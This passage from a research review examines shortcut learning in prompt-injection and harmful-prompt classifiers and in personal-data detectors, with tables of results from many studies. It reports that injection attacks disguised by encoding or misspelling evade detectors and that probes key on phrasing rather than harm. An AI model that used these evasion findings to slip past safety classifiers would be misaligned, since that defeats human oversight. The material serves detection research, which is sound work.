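| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
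| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Even out the datasets' weights only partly | −0.5 |
| Give every category of attack the same weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless texts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete the 22 suspected shortcut features | +0.7 |

Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist. But reweighting probably had little chance of working, because every text in a dataset of only attacks has the same label, however much weight it gets.

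The second remedy is the most informative. A probe takes a weighted sum of activations, which measures how far a text lies in a certain direction. Fomin found the 16 directions most useful for identifying datasets and removed them from the activations before training the safety probe. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions barely changed the overall result. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to contain some of the evidence of harm too, much as group names were partly useful for recognising hate speech in Ramponi and Tonelli's experiments.

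### How much of the gap is a shortcut?

A classifier can fail on a new dataset without having learned any shortcut. The dataset may contain a kind of attack that is missing from the training data, or its makers may have defined malicious and harmless differently. Mosscap, for instance, consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and after the merger it was the only dataset of that kind. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy fell by another 2.6 points.

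*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) gives the best support for this objection. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts designed so that neither an instruction's position nor words such as "ignore" would reveal the label. A small language model fine-tuned on these prompts was 100% accurate on a random test sample, but only 75.5% accurate on a test set with three kinds of attack missing from training. It did worst on attacks disguised by encoding or misspelling, catching only 18.2% of them.

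Adding just 24 examples of two missing kinds of attack raised accuracy on part of the test set from 66.7% to 96.5%, while a larger training set or a larger model made no comparable difference. That suggests the errors came mainly from the lack of examples of those attacks. But Akhi's data has no category of harmless encoded text, so the classifier may have fixed its errors by learning a new shortcut, that anything encoded is malicious.

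Fomin's results for datasets that contain both labels address part of the objection. Knowing which of these datasets a text came from reveals little about its label, so the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing should mostly disappear if it came only from recognising single-label datasets. Fomin still found a gap of 12.5 percentage points on five mixed datasets, excluding a sixth that is 95% malicious.

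Differences in difficulty between datasets don't fully explain these results either. If a dataset is simply hard, the probe should score low on it whether or not it has trained on other texts from that dataset, as happens with Deepset. On Jayavibhav, the probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other texts from the dataset and 69.1% when it had not, so it must have learned something from those texts that it didn't learn from the other datasets.

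That something could be a wording habit of whoever wrote Jayavibhav's attacks, but it could also be legitimate, such as a kind of attack or a definition of "malicious" that only this dataset has. The mixed datasets also count against the simplest shortcut explanation, because a probe can't reach 94.5% on a half-malicious dataset just by recognising where the texts came from. The 8.4-point drop in AUC is therefore a good measure of how much cross-validation overstated the probe's performance, but at best an upper limit on how much shortcuts contributed. Separating the explanations requires changing a prompt's wording independently of its harmfulness.

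### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained on one malicious and one harmless dataset, simply merged. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new texts from the same two datasets, but did much worse on other datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval (malicious) and Alpaca (harmless) caught 41.7% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench.

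Fomin's probe for the same Llama model caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training in turn. Training on many datasets evidently helped, but AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, and the probe was still trained on one when tested on the other. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes, which classifies text by how often its words and short phrases occur with each label. Naive Bayes uses no language model and doesn't interpret sentences, yet its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. A probe's high score on these datasets is therefore no evidence that it recognises harm, though the comparison doesn't prove that the probes used the same words.

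GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that recognises harm should not flag the new prompts, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them, depending on the model and the datasets.

Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions so that they no longer had the typical phrasing of malicious prompts. These are the shares of prompts based on AdvBench that the probes wrongly flagged:

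| Model | Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The prompts were meant to be harmless in both columns, so the phrasing probably accounts for most of the difference. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than Fomin's gap, since a missing kind of attack or a different definition of harm can't explain why a probe flags a prompt about bread. However, GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and a probe might react to such odd phrases. The paraphrases may also have made the prompts more like Alpaca's in ways unrelated to attacks.

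Single words mattered as well. On XSTest's safe prompts, which only sound unsafe, the probes had a false positive rate of 40–80%.

Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether the original prompts were malicious. The three models identified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and made almost no mistakes on harmless ones. The models could evidently identify these prompts as harmful, even though probes trained on their activations relied on something other than harmfulness. The questions did not cover the rewritten prompts, so it is unclear how the models would have judged those.

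### Which of two perfect clues does a model learn?

When a training set merges one malicious dataset with one harmless one, harm and phrasing can predict the label equally well, and the loss alone doesn't favour either. Researchers studied this kind of ambiguity by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate code with Spanish text from English prose. The model could do this by recognising either the language or the presence of code. When they tested it on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

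The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features, including tone, sentence length, capital letters and harmful advice. These gave 663 usable pairs. For each pair they fine-tuned the model and also trained probes on its activations. The results fitted a simple rule, similar to the ratings of chess players, in which every feature has a strength *s*:

preference for feature A over feature B ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

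Feature strengths estimated without a given pair correctly predicted which feature would win in that pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models.

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the pattern. Let **a** be the average change in the activations when a text has feature A, and **b** the same for feature B. If the two features always occur together in training, the probe learns to look in the direction **a** + **b**. Relative to the midpoint between the groups, a test passage with A but not B lies in the direction **a** − **b**. Apart from a constant factor, its score is

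(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

If **a** has a length of 3 and **b** a length of 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, which is positive, so the probe puts the passage in the group that had feature A. The feature that changes the activations more determines the group, whatever the developer wanted the probe to learn. The calculation is approximate because features in real text don't add up so neatly, and it describes fine-tuned models much less well.

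The strongest features included language and "leetspeak" (writing "4" for "a" and "3" for "e"), which affect the whole passage. Harmful advice, lying and flattery were among the weakest. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which probes relied on a prompt's phrasing even though harm fitted the labels equally well. After fine-tuning, a larger model with 27 billion parameters was more likely to rely on harmfulness over competing features. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped fine-tuned models but hardly changed the probes.

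The passages were synthetic, and real mergers rarely have two features that coincide perfectly. An AI system also ran most of the experiments, and no human reviewed its code in detail, so the overall ranking is more trustworthy than any single number.

The researchers could often correct a wrong choice by adding one of the missing combinations to the training data. In the first example, this would mean adding English code with the same label as the Spanish code, so that language no longer perfectly predicts the label. Across all pairs, this fix led to the right answer on the remaining combination 69% of the time. It usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one, and most failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

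## How personal-data datasets are built and labelled

Real text is harder to obtain for personal-data detection than for toxicity research, because the texts a detector most needs to learn from, such as medical records, are the ones that organisations may not publish. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, explain that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws, an organisation needs a legal ground, usually consent, before it can share personal data. Asking everyone mentioned in a large collection for consent is often impossible. Heider and Meystre (2024), in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, tested six systems for removing identifiers from medical notes. They can't release one of their four test collections, which consists of 728 notes from their own university with the real identifiers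 still in place.

Most public datasets contain altered or invented data. Their makers replace the identifiers in real text, fill sentence templates with generated values, or have a language model write the whole text.

### Real text with invented identifiers

The best-known altered datasets come from i2b2 (now n2c2), a series of US competitions in processing medical notes. The 2006 dataset has 889 hospital discharge summaries, the 2014 dataset has 1,304 records of 296 patients, and the 2016 dataset has 1,000 psychiatric notes. All three came from one hospital group, Partners HealthCare.

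For the 2014 dataset, two annotators marked the identifiers in each record separately and then resolved their disagreements. Their agreement, measured as F1, was 0.89 for whole items and 0.93 for tokens. The team then replaced each identifier with a realistic substitute of the same kind. Researchers who use such datasets test their systems on the substitutes, as *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* explains.

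Replacing the identifiers in real notes with substitutes keeps the notes' abbreviations, mistakes and odd layouts, and the natural amount of personal data, but the substitute values are less natural. If a team draws every surname from the same list, a detector can do well in training and testing by memorising the list. Pilán and colleagues report that the best models have an F1 above 0.98 on the 2014 notes, but that score is for substitute identifiers in one hospital group's records.

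Annotators also cannot replace identifiers they overlook. A missed name stays in the text, where it exposes a real patient and trains the detector to treat the name as ordinary text. The 2016 dataset is no longer available because of privacy concerns, even though its makers had removed the identifiers they found.

### Templates and generated values

A developer can avoid using real people's data by writing a sentence with gaps, such as "My name is … and my number is …", and filling the gaps with a program. The usual tool is Faker, a free library that generates names, addresses, phone numbers and other values for many countries. The labels have exact boundaries because the program inserts each value at a known position.

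However, sentences built from templates repeat. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) describes a benchmark, bundled with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, that has 100 texts but only seven templates. If a detector handles one template badly, that could affect about a seventh of the test. The generated values can also be unrealistic. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) gives an example in which Faker places a woman at "426 Jordy Lodge Cartwrightshire" in South Carolina. The address is complete and correctly formatted, but few real American addresses look like it.

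The most widely used synthetic datasets are the PII-Masking sets from the organisation Ai4Privacy, which advertises more than three million labelled entries with 109 kinds of label. PII-Masking-300k, a popular benchmark, covers six languages. Published accounts differ on how Ai4Privacy makes its data. Savkin and colleagues say that it uses proprietary algorithms, while *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) describes automatic generation with some human involvement in labelling. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) calls the text templated and limited in variety. Outsiders don't have access to the generator, so they can only guess at its patterns from the finished texts.

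### Text written by language models

Language models can vary the sentences far more than templates do. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, trained a detector on 4,910 texts written by a large language model. For each text, a program picked requirements such as the document type, language, tone and kinds of personal data, and the language model wrote the text and its labels together. No human annotators checked the labels.

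SPY, a dataset of 4,197 legal questions and 4,491 medical consultations, combines a language model with Faker. Savkin and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. The model Llama-3-70B writes a question in the voice of an invented person, without any personal data.
2. The model adds placeholders for the author's name, address, phone number and other details.
3. Faker supplies values for the placeholders, and these get labels.
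4. The model adds names, addresses and other details that don't belong to the author, and these get no labels.

In one of the resulting texts, a marketing coordinator named Nuria Batista asks about a dispute and mentions the attorney Emily Brown of 123 Main St, San Francisco. Only Batista's details count as personal data.

The last two steps may have introduced an artefact. Faker wrote the labelled values and Llama wrote the unlabelled ones, so the style of a value could reveal its label. "123 Main St" is the kind of stock address a language model readily invents, and it looks nothing like "Jordy Lodge". A detector could learn that difference instead of learning to identify who is writing. Savkin and colleagues did not test for this.

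Developers also tend to pack generated texts with personal data. Savkin and colleagues compare SPY with a set of real student essays from a Kaggle competition, of which only 24% contain any personal data. The public part of that set has 1,365 student names but only six phone numbers and two street addresses. SPY texts average nearly seven labelled items each, and each of the seven types appears more than 3,300 times in both the legal and the medical half. Texts in REDACT, a multilingual benchmark, average 24 items. Such dense data gives a detector enough examples of rare types, but it may also train it to predict personal data almost everywhere.

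The position of an item can also become predictable. Llama was instructed to spread placeholders evenly through the text, but in the legal questions, 55% of the authors' names are in the first quarter, compared with 7% of the identification numbers. Some of this is realistic, since people often introduce themselves first.

### Court cases with real names

The Text Anonymization Benchmark uses 1,268 real judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The court names applicants in its published cases unless they ask for anonymity, and Pilán and colleagues excluded the cases it had anonymised.

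Twelve law students annotated the cases, averaging 22 minutes on each. They received the name of one person to protect and marked everything in the text that might be personal information, including dates, organisations and job titles. Then they decided which items a reader could use to identify that person, alone or in combination. Details about other people needed masking only if they helped to identify that person. The students left 32% of the marked items visible.

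An item's type doesn't determine its label. In the dataset by Pilán and colleagues, student annotators masked 90% of dates but only 32% of organisations. A text can also have several correct solutions, because hiding either a birth date or an employer may be enough to prevent identification. The researchers therefore kept each annotator's choices rather than merging them by vote, which is the usual practice for toxicity datasets.

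But real documents have regularities too. The judgments follow a fixed structure with standard phrases, such as "The applicant was born in 1980 and lives in Van". A detector trained on them could learn to rely on those phrases, which don't occur in emails or chats.

### What counts as personal data

Whether a detector is right depends on the dataset's label policy, the rules for what annotators should mark. Different datasets' policies conflict even in simple cases. The table includes Presidio, a Microsoft detection tool that combines hand-written patterns with a model for recognising names.

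| Text | Personal data according to | Not personal data according to |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Microsoft's chief executive | Presidio | SPY |
| A patient's age of 60 | i2b2 2014 | i2b2 2006 |
| "REDACTED" in place of a name | REDACT | Privacy Filter |
| A friend's private phone number | Privacy Filter | SPY |

The disagreement about ages comes from a US health privacy law that counts only ages over 89 as identifying. The 2014 notes follow a more cautious rule, with every age marked. REDACT includes masked names because Vats and colleagues want to measure whether detectors recognise partly hidden data, whereas OpenAI wants its detector to ignore placeholders. A model that follows OpenAI's policy perfectly would therefore lose points on REDACT.

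Annotators also need a rule for doubtful cases. According to *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, annotators at a San Francisco hospital marked a name as a patient's if they couldn't tell whether it belonged to a patient or a physician. That protects patients, but some labels then reflect the annotators' caution instead of a fact about the text. Cory and Küpper (2026), in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, add that teams must repeat the labelling whenever they change their categories.

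SPY's rule that only the author's details count is the most unusual of these policies. *ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026) applied it to 1,857 Korean documents, including contracts. Of these documents, 703 name at least two people whose names need masking. Lee then created two versions with added items that should stay visible. One follows SPY's method, and the other uses the relations between people, organisations and their details. In the second version, an employee's payroll account needs masking, but the company's account for receiving payments does not.

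Four annotators judged samples from both versions without seeing the labels. They agreed with 88% of the "keep visible" labels based on relations but only 26% of those based on SPY's rule. They agreed with about 96% of the "mask" labels in both versions. The 26% is low partly because Lee counted uncertainty as disagreement, and annotators were uncertain in about two fifths of the SPY-style cases. Lee was also comparing a new method with an older one designed for first-person questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the author-only rule fails for documents about several people, but it doesn't show that three quarters of such labels in SPY itself are wrong.

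### Learning the task or the dataset

OpenAI used SPY to show how well Privacy Filter adapts to new data. These are its scores by token after training on different shares of SPY's training texts:

| Share used for training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 79.5% | 0.545 |
| 1% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 0.879 |
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 0.962 |
| 50% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 0.983 |

The SPY dataset has 8,688 texts, so 1% of its training texts is at most 87. A model can't learn much about names and addresses in general from so few examples. The model tested didn't need to, because it already found 80% of the labelled tokens before any training on SPY.

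Most of the gain from training on 10% of the texts comes from precision. The improvement in precision alone would have raised F1 from 0.545 to 0.87, while the improvement in recall alone would have raised it to 0.58. Privacy Filter therefore mainly learned which details to leave unmarked. OpenAI attributes the low initial precision to the rule that only the author's details count, and the missed items to SPY's unusual account numbers.

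A service that wants to protect only the people who write to it needs to recognise whose details appear in a text. For most other users, the rule is only a convention of this dataset. A clinic that used the retrained detector might leave the details of a patient's relatives exposed, even though the detector's F1 score is almost perfect.

The score also doesn't show how the detector distinguishes authors from other people. It might use the surrounding sentences or the difference between Faker's values and Llama's. Either would work on the validation texts, which came from the same process. Savkin and colleagues trained another model on SPY's legal questions and tested it on the medical ones, then did the reverse. F1 scores ranged from 0.878 to 0.985 across the different types of data, but the values in both sets came from the same sources. A better test would use Faker for other people's details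 as well and check whether precision drops, but neither team reports one.

Other detectors also struggle with SPY if they haven't trained on it. Zaratiana and colleagues ran five of them, including Privacy Filter and their own, on 200 of its texts. F1 for exact spans was between 0.37 and 0.47, and roughly half to three quarters of each detector's flags counted as wrong. These scores are not comparable with OpenAI's, which are by token. SPY is synthetic, as is the data Zaratiana and colleagues used to train their detector, so their result shows only that training on one generated dataset transfers to another. They mistakenly describe SPY as naturally occurring text and conclude that their training data prepares a detector for real documents.

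### Missing labels in PII-Masking-300k

Privacy Filter did much better on PII-Masking-300k, with a token F1 of 0.960, although OpenAI had not trained it on that dataset's training texts. OpenAI's staff noticed that many of the filter's apparent errors were faults in the dataset's labels, and audited the labels.

They first corrected obvious faults with fixed rules, for example by removing labels from filler such as "Unknown". The score of 0.960 already includes these corrections. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the spans that only Privacy Filter had marked and found the 10,000 or so missing labels, spread over 8,000 examples. OpenAI's breakdown by language covers about 47,700 examples, so roughly one in six had a missing label.

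If the 100 decisions that human reviewers confirmed were a random sample, GPT-5.4 was probably wrong in fewer than 3% of cases. But the reviewers marked whether they agreed with its decisions, which may have made them less critical than if they had judged the spans independently.

Leaving these spans out of the scoring raised F1 only to 0.974, because Privacy Filter was already right about most of the data. But precision rose from 94.0% to 96.8%, which means that nearly half of the tokens counted as wrongly flagged were in spans with missing labels.

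But this correction could only raise the score, because OpenAI looked for missing labels only where its model had flagged something. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pieces of personal data, of which annotators labelled 900. A detector flags 880 of the labelled pieces, 60 of the 100 unlabelled ones, and nothing else. Its F1 is 0.957 at first, and 0.989 after an audit excludes the 60 flags that were wrongly counted as errors. Its true F1 is 0.969, because it also missed 40 unlabelled pieces, which an audit of its flags cannot find.

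OpenAI did not use the reverse check, on labelled spans that Privacy Filter had missed, because it was not reliable enough. Removing wrong labels from those spans would have raised the score further, but it wouldn't have revealed any personal data that both the dataset and the model had missed. Finding such data requires someone to read texts without starting from the model's output. Vats and colleagues did this for REDACT, where they reviewed 25 texts and estimated the share of missed items at below 3.3%.

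### Sums that look like identifiers

Transcripts of real mathematics lessons contain many harmless numbers, which datasets written to contain personal data may lack. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 tutoring sessions from a US platform that had already redacted them with Presidio and its own rules, and could not share the original text.

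Zhou and colleagues turned the sessions into the MathEd-PII dataset by having a language model read each redacted message in context, judge whether it had contained personal data, and write a plausible replacement. Three researchers reviewed the results for 100 sessions and revised the model's instructions until they had resolved at least 95% of the faults they found. They then ran the model on all the sessions.

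Of the 4,648 redacted messages, 65% contained at least one redaction that the model classified as wrong. The number of labels fell from 5,263 to 1,995, even though the model also found personal data in 201 messages where the platform had missed it. Labels for driver's licences fell from 941 to two, and those for course numbers from 1,103 to 40. In one message, a student had apparently divided 9,351 by 7, and the platform's software had replaced the digits after the decimal point with a driver's licence tag.

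More than half of the wrong redactions were in passages dense with mathematics, which made up 37% of the text. Zhou and colleagues had tuned the boundaries of these passages to capture as many wrong redactions and as few right ones as possible. This exaggerates the contrast, but mathematical passages captured a larger share of the wrong redactions under every setting they tried. The software also treated characters in word problems, such as an Alex with five apples, as real people. It missed 159 real names, and in simulated examples Presidio recognised "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia".

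On the finished dataset, a version of Presidio wrongly marked 3,386 items as dates, although the transcripts contained only three real ones. Its overall F1 was 0.379. The language model Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.821 when its instructions included whether each message was mathematical. It scored 0.818 with a basic prompt, although Zhou and colleagues emphasise the value of the fuller instructions. The comparison with Presidio may favour language models, because a language model determined which labels were correct.

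Presidio's errors with numbers come largely from hand-written patterns, so they don't show that a detector learned a shortcut from training data. But a trained detector could make similar errors if nearly every long number in its training texts is a phone or account number. Developers could make that less likely by including sums, measurements and order quantities that look like identifiers and labelling them as background.

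## What personal-data detectors rely on

The tutoring platform's software put a driver's licence tag in the middle of a long decimal because of the value's form. A detector can also use the words around a value, and it can recognise values from its training data. In the message "Call Priya on 020 7946 0018", the grouping of the digits and the word "call" both suggest a phone number, and "Priya" is easier to detect if the name appeared in the training data. People use all these clues too, but a detector can rely on one so heavily that it misses personal data without that clue or marks harmless text that has it.

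### The form of the value

A US social security number consists of three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens, so a hand-written pattern can find it in any sentence, however badly written. Names and places have no fixed format.

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how three kinds of detector cope with untidy writing. spaCy, an open-source language library, includes a model that learned to label names and places from annotated text. Presidio combines that model with patterns. Qwen2.5-3B is a small general language model, which they prompted to list the personal data in a text. They ran all three on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, with run-on sentences, abbreviations, typos and mixtures of languages. A detection counted if it overlapped the labelled item and had the right type. These are some of the recall figures:

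| Type | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.863 |
| Social security number | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| Credit card number | 0.900 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.543 |
| Person | 0.967 | 0.951 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Location | 0.725 | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.471 |

Presidio's patterns worked well when the format stayed the same. They failed on email addresses written out in words, such as "eugenewalker at example dot com", and on phone numbers with extensions. They also produced many false positives. Presidio found every date of birth in the messy texts, but only 49% of its date flags were right, because it also marked numbers such as "6574". In the tutoring transcripts, Zhou and colleagues' language model classified 93% of the platform's phone-number redactions as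 wrong.

Location recall fell from 0.725 to 0.457 for both spaCy and Presidio. These are not independent results, because Presidio gets its locations from spaCy's model. Qwen's drop is partly due to the labels. Qwen often included the town in a longer address span, which counted as a missed location even though the software would still have masked the town.

The test has its own artefacts because Zafar and Nowaczyk made the texts from templates, with only eight for each kind of messiness, and filled them with values invented by Faker. Towns such as "Salaston" appear in no training data, and "South Melissaside" contains a first name, so a detector that labels it a person makes an understandable mistake. Zafar and Nowaczyk expect larger losses in real use, but real messages mostly mention real towns, which detectors may recognise more easily.

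Invented towns probably lowered recall in both sets, because Faker supplied the values for both, so they can't easily explain why recall was so much lower in the messy texts. The spaCy model may have used punctuation and sentence structure to recognise unfamiliar towns in the tidy texts, but couldn't do so in the messy ones. A few difficult templates could also have contributed to the gap.

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on a similar set of unusual formats. Recall was 0.976 for web and email addresses written with "[dot]" or similar, but 0.674 for numbers spelled out in words and 0.631 for values broken up by extra spaces. Precision was only 0.273 for values spelled in the phonetic alphabet, partly because the filter mistook words such as "charlie" and "oscar" for people's names. OpenAI reports no scores for the same values in their usual format, so it is unclear how much each unusual format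 lowered the scores.

Another of its tests gives personal data a misleading description, so that form and context conflict. In one text, "07.08.2001 13:40" is described as a cheese-aging batch code but labeled as a real date and time. Recall on 178 such examples was 0.687. The labels are debatable, because a reader with no other information would probably believe the description. A detector that looked only at form could do better on this test than one that also used context.

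### Partly hidden and sensitive data

Vats and colleagues built REDACT, a multilingual benchmark that separates complete items such as "John Smith" from partial ones such as "J. Smith" and masked ones such as "[NAME]". They ran five detectors on 1,000 of its texts. Presidio found 23% of the complete items, 2% of the partial ones and 7% of the masked ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%, but both did worse on masked items.

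This is consistent with Presidio depending on complete forms and the language models filling in the missing parts from context. But partial and complete items may also differ in type, language or surrounding text. REDACT's generator can change one property of the text while keeping the personal data fixed, which would help separate these effects, but Vats and colleagues have not yet reported results from that mode.

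The items are also sorted by sensitivity. The high tier includes religion, health, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth, while the low tier includes details such as cities and job titles.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | Recall, high tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
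| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio's recall was 0.23 in the low tier and 0.07 in the high tier. The other four detectors, including GLiNER (an open model that finds whatever types of item the user names), did best in the high tier. Much of Presidio's failure probably comes from limited coverage, since a pattern for digits can't match "Religion: Catholic". Vats and colleagues attribute much of Privacy Filter's 0.57 to its broad label for account numbers, and report that religion remained difficult.

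They warn that the language models may have done well because generated texts name a religion or an illness in plain, distinctive words. Real people often mention such things indirectly. The tiers are also uncertain. Two annotators agreed on 90.5% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, so most of this agreement could have arisen by chance.

Privacy Filter's F1 scores of 0.512 on REDACT and 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k measure different things. REDACT has 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, while PII-Masking-300k has six languages, and OpenAI left out the types for which its filter has no category. On REDACT, the filter loses points for missing types it was never meant to find, such as job titles and religions. REDACT also labels a full name three times, once as a whole and once for each part, and all five detectors did poorly on the parts.

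The scoring also differs. OpenAI's 0.960 is scored by token, while Vats and colleagues count whole items and accept any overlapping detection of the right type. When they required exact spans, the filter's F1 fell to 0.171, so it often found an item but marked different boundaries from the dataset's. Presidio's scores also vary widely between tests, from 0.195 on REDACT to 0.762 on Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy texts.

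### The words around the value

To measure how much Privacy Filter depends on context, OpenAI had language models write about 3,500 short English examples. In one version, a phrase before the value explains it ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"). In another, the phrase comes after the value, and the last version contains only the value. The table shows the filter's recall.

| Category | Phrase before | Phrase after | No phrase |
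|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Passwords and keys | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| Account numbers | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Web addresses | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| All | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

The filter hardly needs context to detect email addresses, which have an unmistakable form, but it needs a great deal to detect phone numbers. Its low recall on phone numbers without an accompanying phrase isn't much of a fault, because a string like "442 222 47571" could also be an order number or a part number.

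Recall depended on whether the phrase came before or after the personal data, even though both versions contain the same information and a human reader would understand either. Compared with no phrase at all, a phrase before a phone number raised recall by 60 percentage points, while a phrase after it raised recall by only 26. For passwords and keys, the phrase helped little unless it came first.

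The filter reads in both directions, so it can use words that come later. But OpenAI first trained the model to predict text from left to right and converted it afterwards, so it may still be better at using what comes before. The training data may also contribute, because forms, logs and emails usually put the label first ("Phone: …"), and a detector that learns from such text gets far more practice with that order. OpenAI did not test either explanation.

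The gap is also harder to interpret because the "after" version puts the value first in the text. The filter may miss values because they start the text rather than because the explanation comes late. Adding a few neutral words before the value would show which is the cause. Some of the missed phone numbers may also have received another label. Without a phrase, a quarter of the filter's account-number flags were wrong, and if some of those were phone numbers, the software would have masked them anyway.

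A detector can also miss personal data when the context that identifies it is too far away. In another of OpenAI's tests, the writer says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number much later in the conversation. Recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contains too few such cases. The architecture also sets a limit, because information can travel at most 128 tokens in either direction in each of the model's eight layers. An announcement more than 1,024 tokens away therefore can't influence the label.

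Context also affects whether detectors find names, even though Privacy Filter finds most of them without an explanatory phrase. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) put thousands of names into 32 templates from customer service chats and ran commercial and open-source detectors on the resulting text. On average, the detectors missed 6% of the names in the easiest template and every name in the hardest.

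*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test using 100 templates based on real hospital discharge notes. Most of the nine detectors found a name more often when its usual gender matched nearby words such as "Mrs" or "son", although the differences were uncertain. Two of the hardest notes had names scattered through long lists of medication, where the surrounding words give almost no help.

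### Familiar and unfamiliar names

*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020) found that name recognisers relied mainly on knowing certain words as names and less on context. The paper suggests this may be because, in the examples studied, relying mostly on context would have given the wrong answer almost as often as the right one, so training did little to reinforce the use of context.

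Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested whether newer language models do the same. They collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, and put them into two-sentence texts that could be about a person or a thing. In one example, somebody finds traces of Adomite at a work site and mentions a culprit. Adomite is a surname that differs by one letter from the mineral adamite, and popular models labelled it as a substance.

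GPT-5 found 72% of the unusual names, compared with 97% of 200 popular American first names. It found only 12% of the names that resemble minerals. The test is deliberately hard because the wording fits either a person or something else, so a model has to judge by the spelling. In a survey of 204 people that focused on names models often got wrong, respondents recognised 66% of those names as people's names. The results therefore show what a model relies on when the context is ambiguous, not how often it misses unusual names in ordinary text.

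Adding a warning about unusual names and one example to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall from 0.78 to 0.95. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash reached 0.92–0.93 without these additions. Large models therefore miss fewer unusual names than before, but the small detectors that companies run on their own computers may not have improved as much.

Unfamiliar names were also more vulnerable to misleading context. Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its chatbot, has a language model summarise conversations and leave out names. Pham and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to rephrase a text. When the users also asked it to keep the unusual name intact, even if it looked like a typo, the share of summaries containing the name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. For popular names, the share stayed at 7.6%, mostly from names such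 as Austin and Virginia, which are also places. Clio later groups the summaries and checks them for private details, so fewer names would reach its final output.

### Swapping names between groups

If detectors depend on familiarity, people with names that are rare in the training data get less protection. Mansfield and colleagues tested this on Presidio and services from Amazon and Google by putting names associated with different ethnic groups into the same templates. The table shows the share of first names that each detector missed, using names from US mortgage applications and from births in New York City.

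| Names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage data: Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Mortgage data: White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| New York births: Asian and Pacific Islander | 21.3% | 43.6% | 22.0% |
| New York births: Black | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| New York births: White | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |

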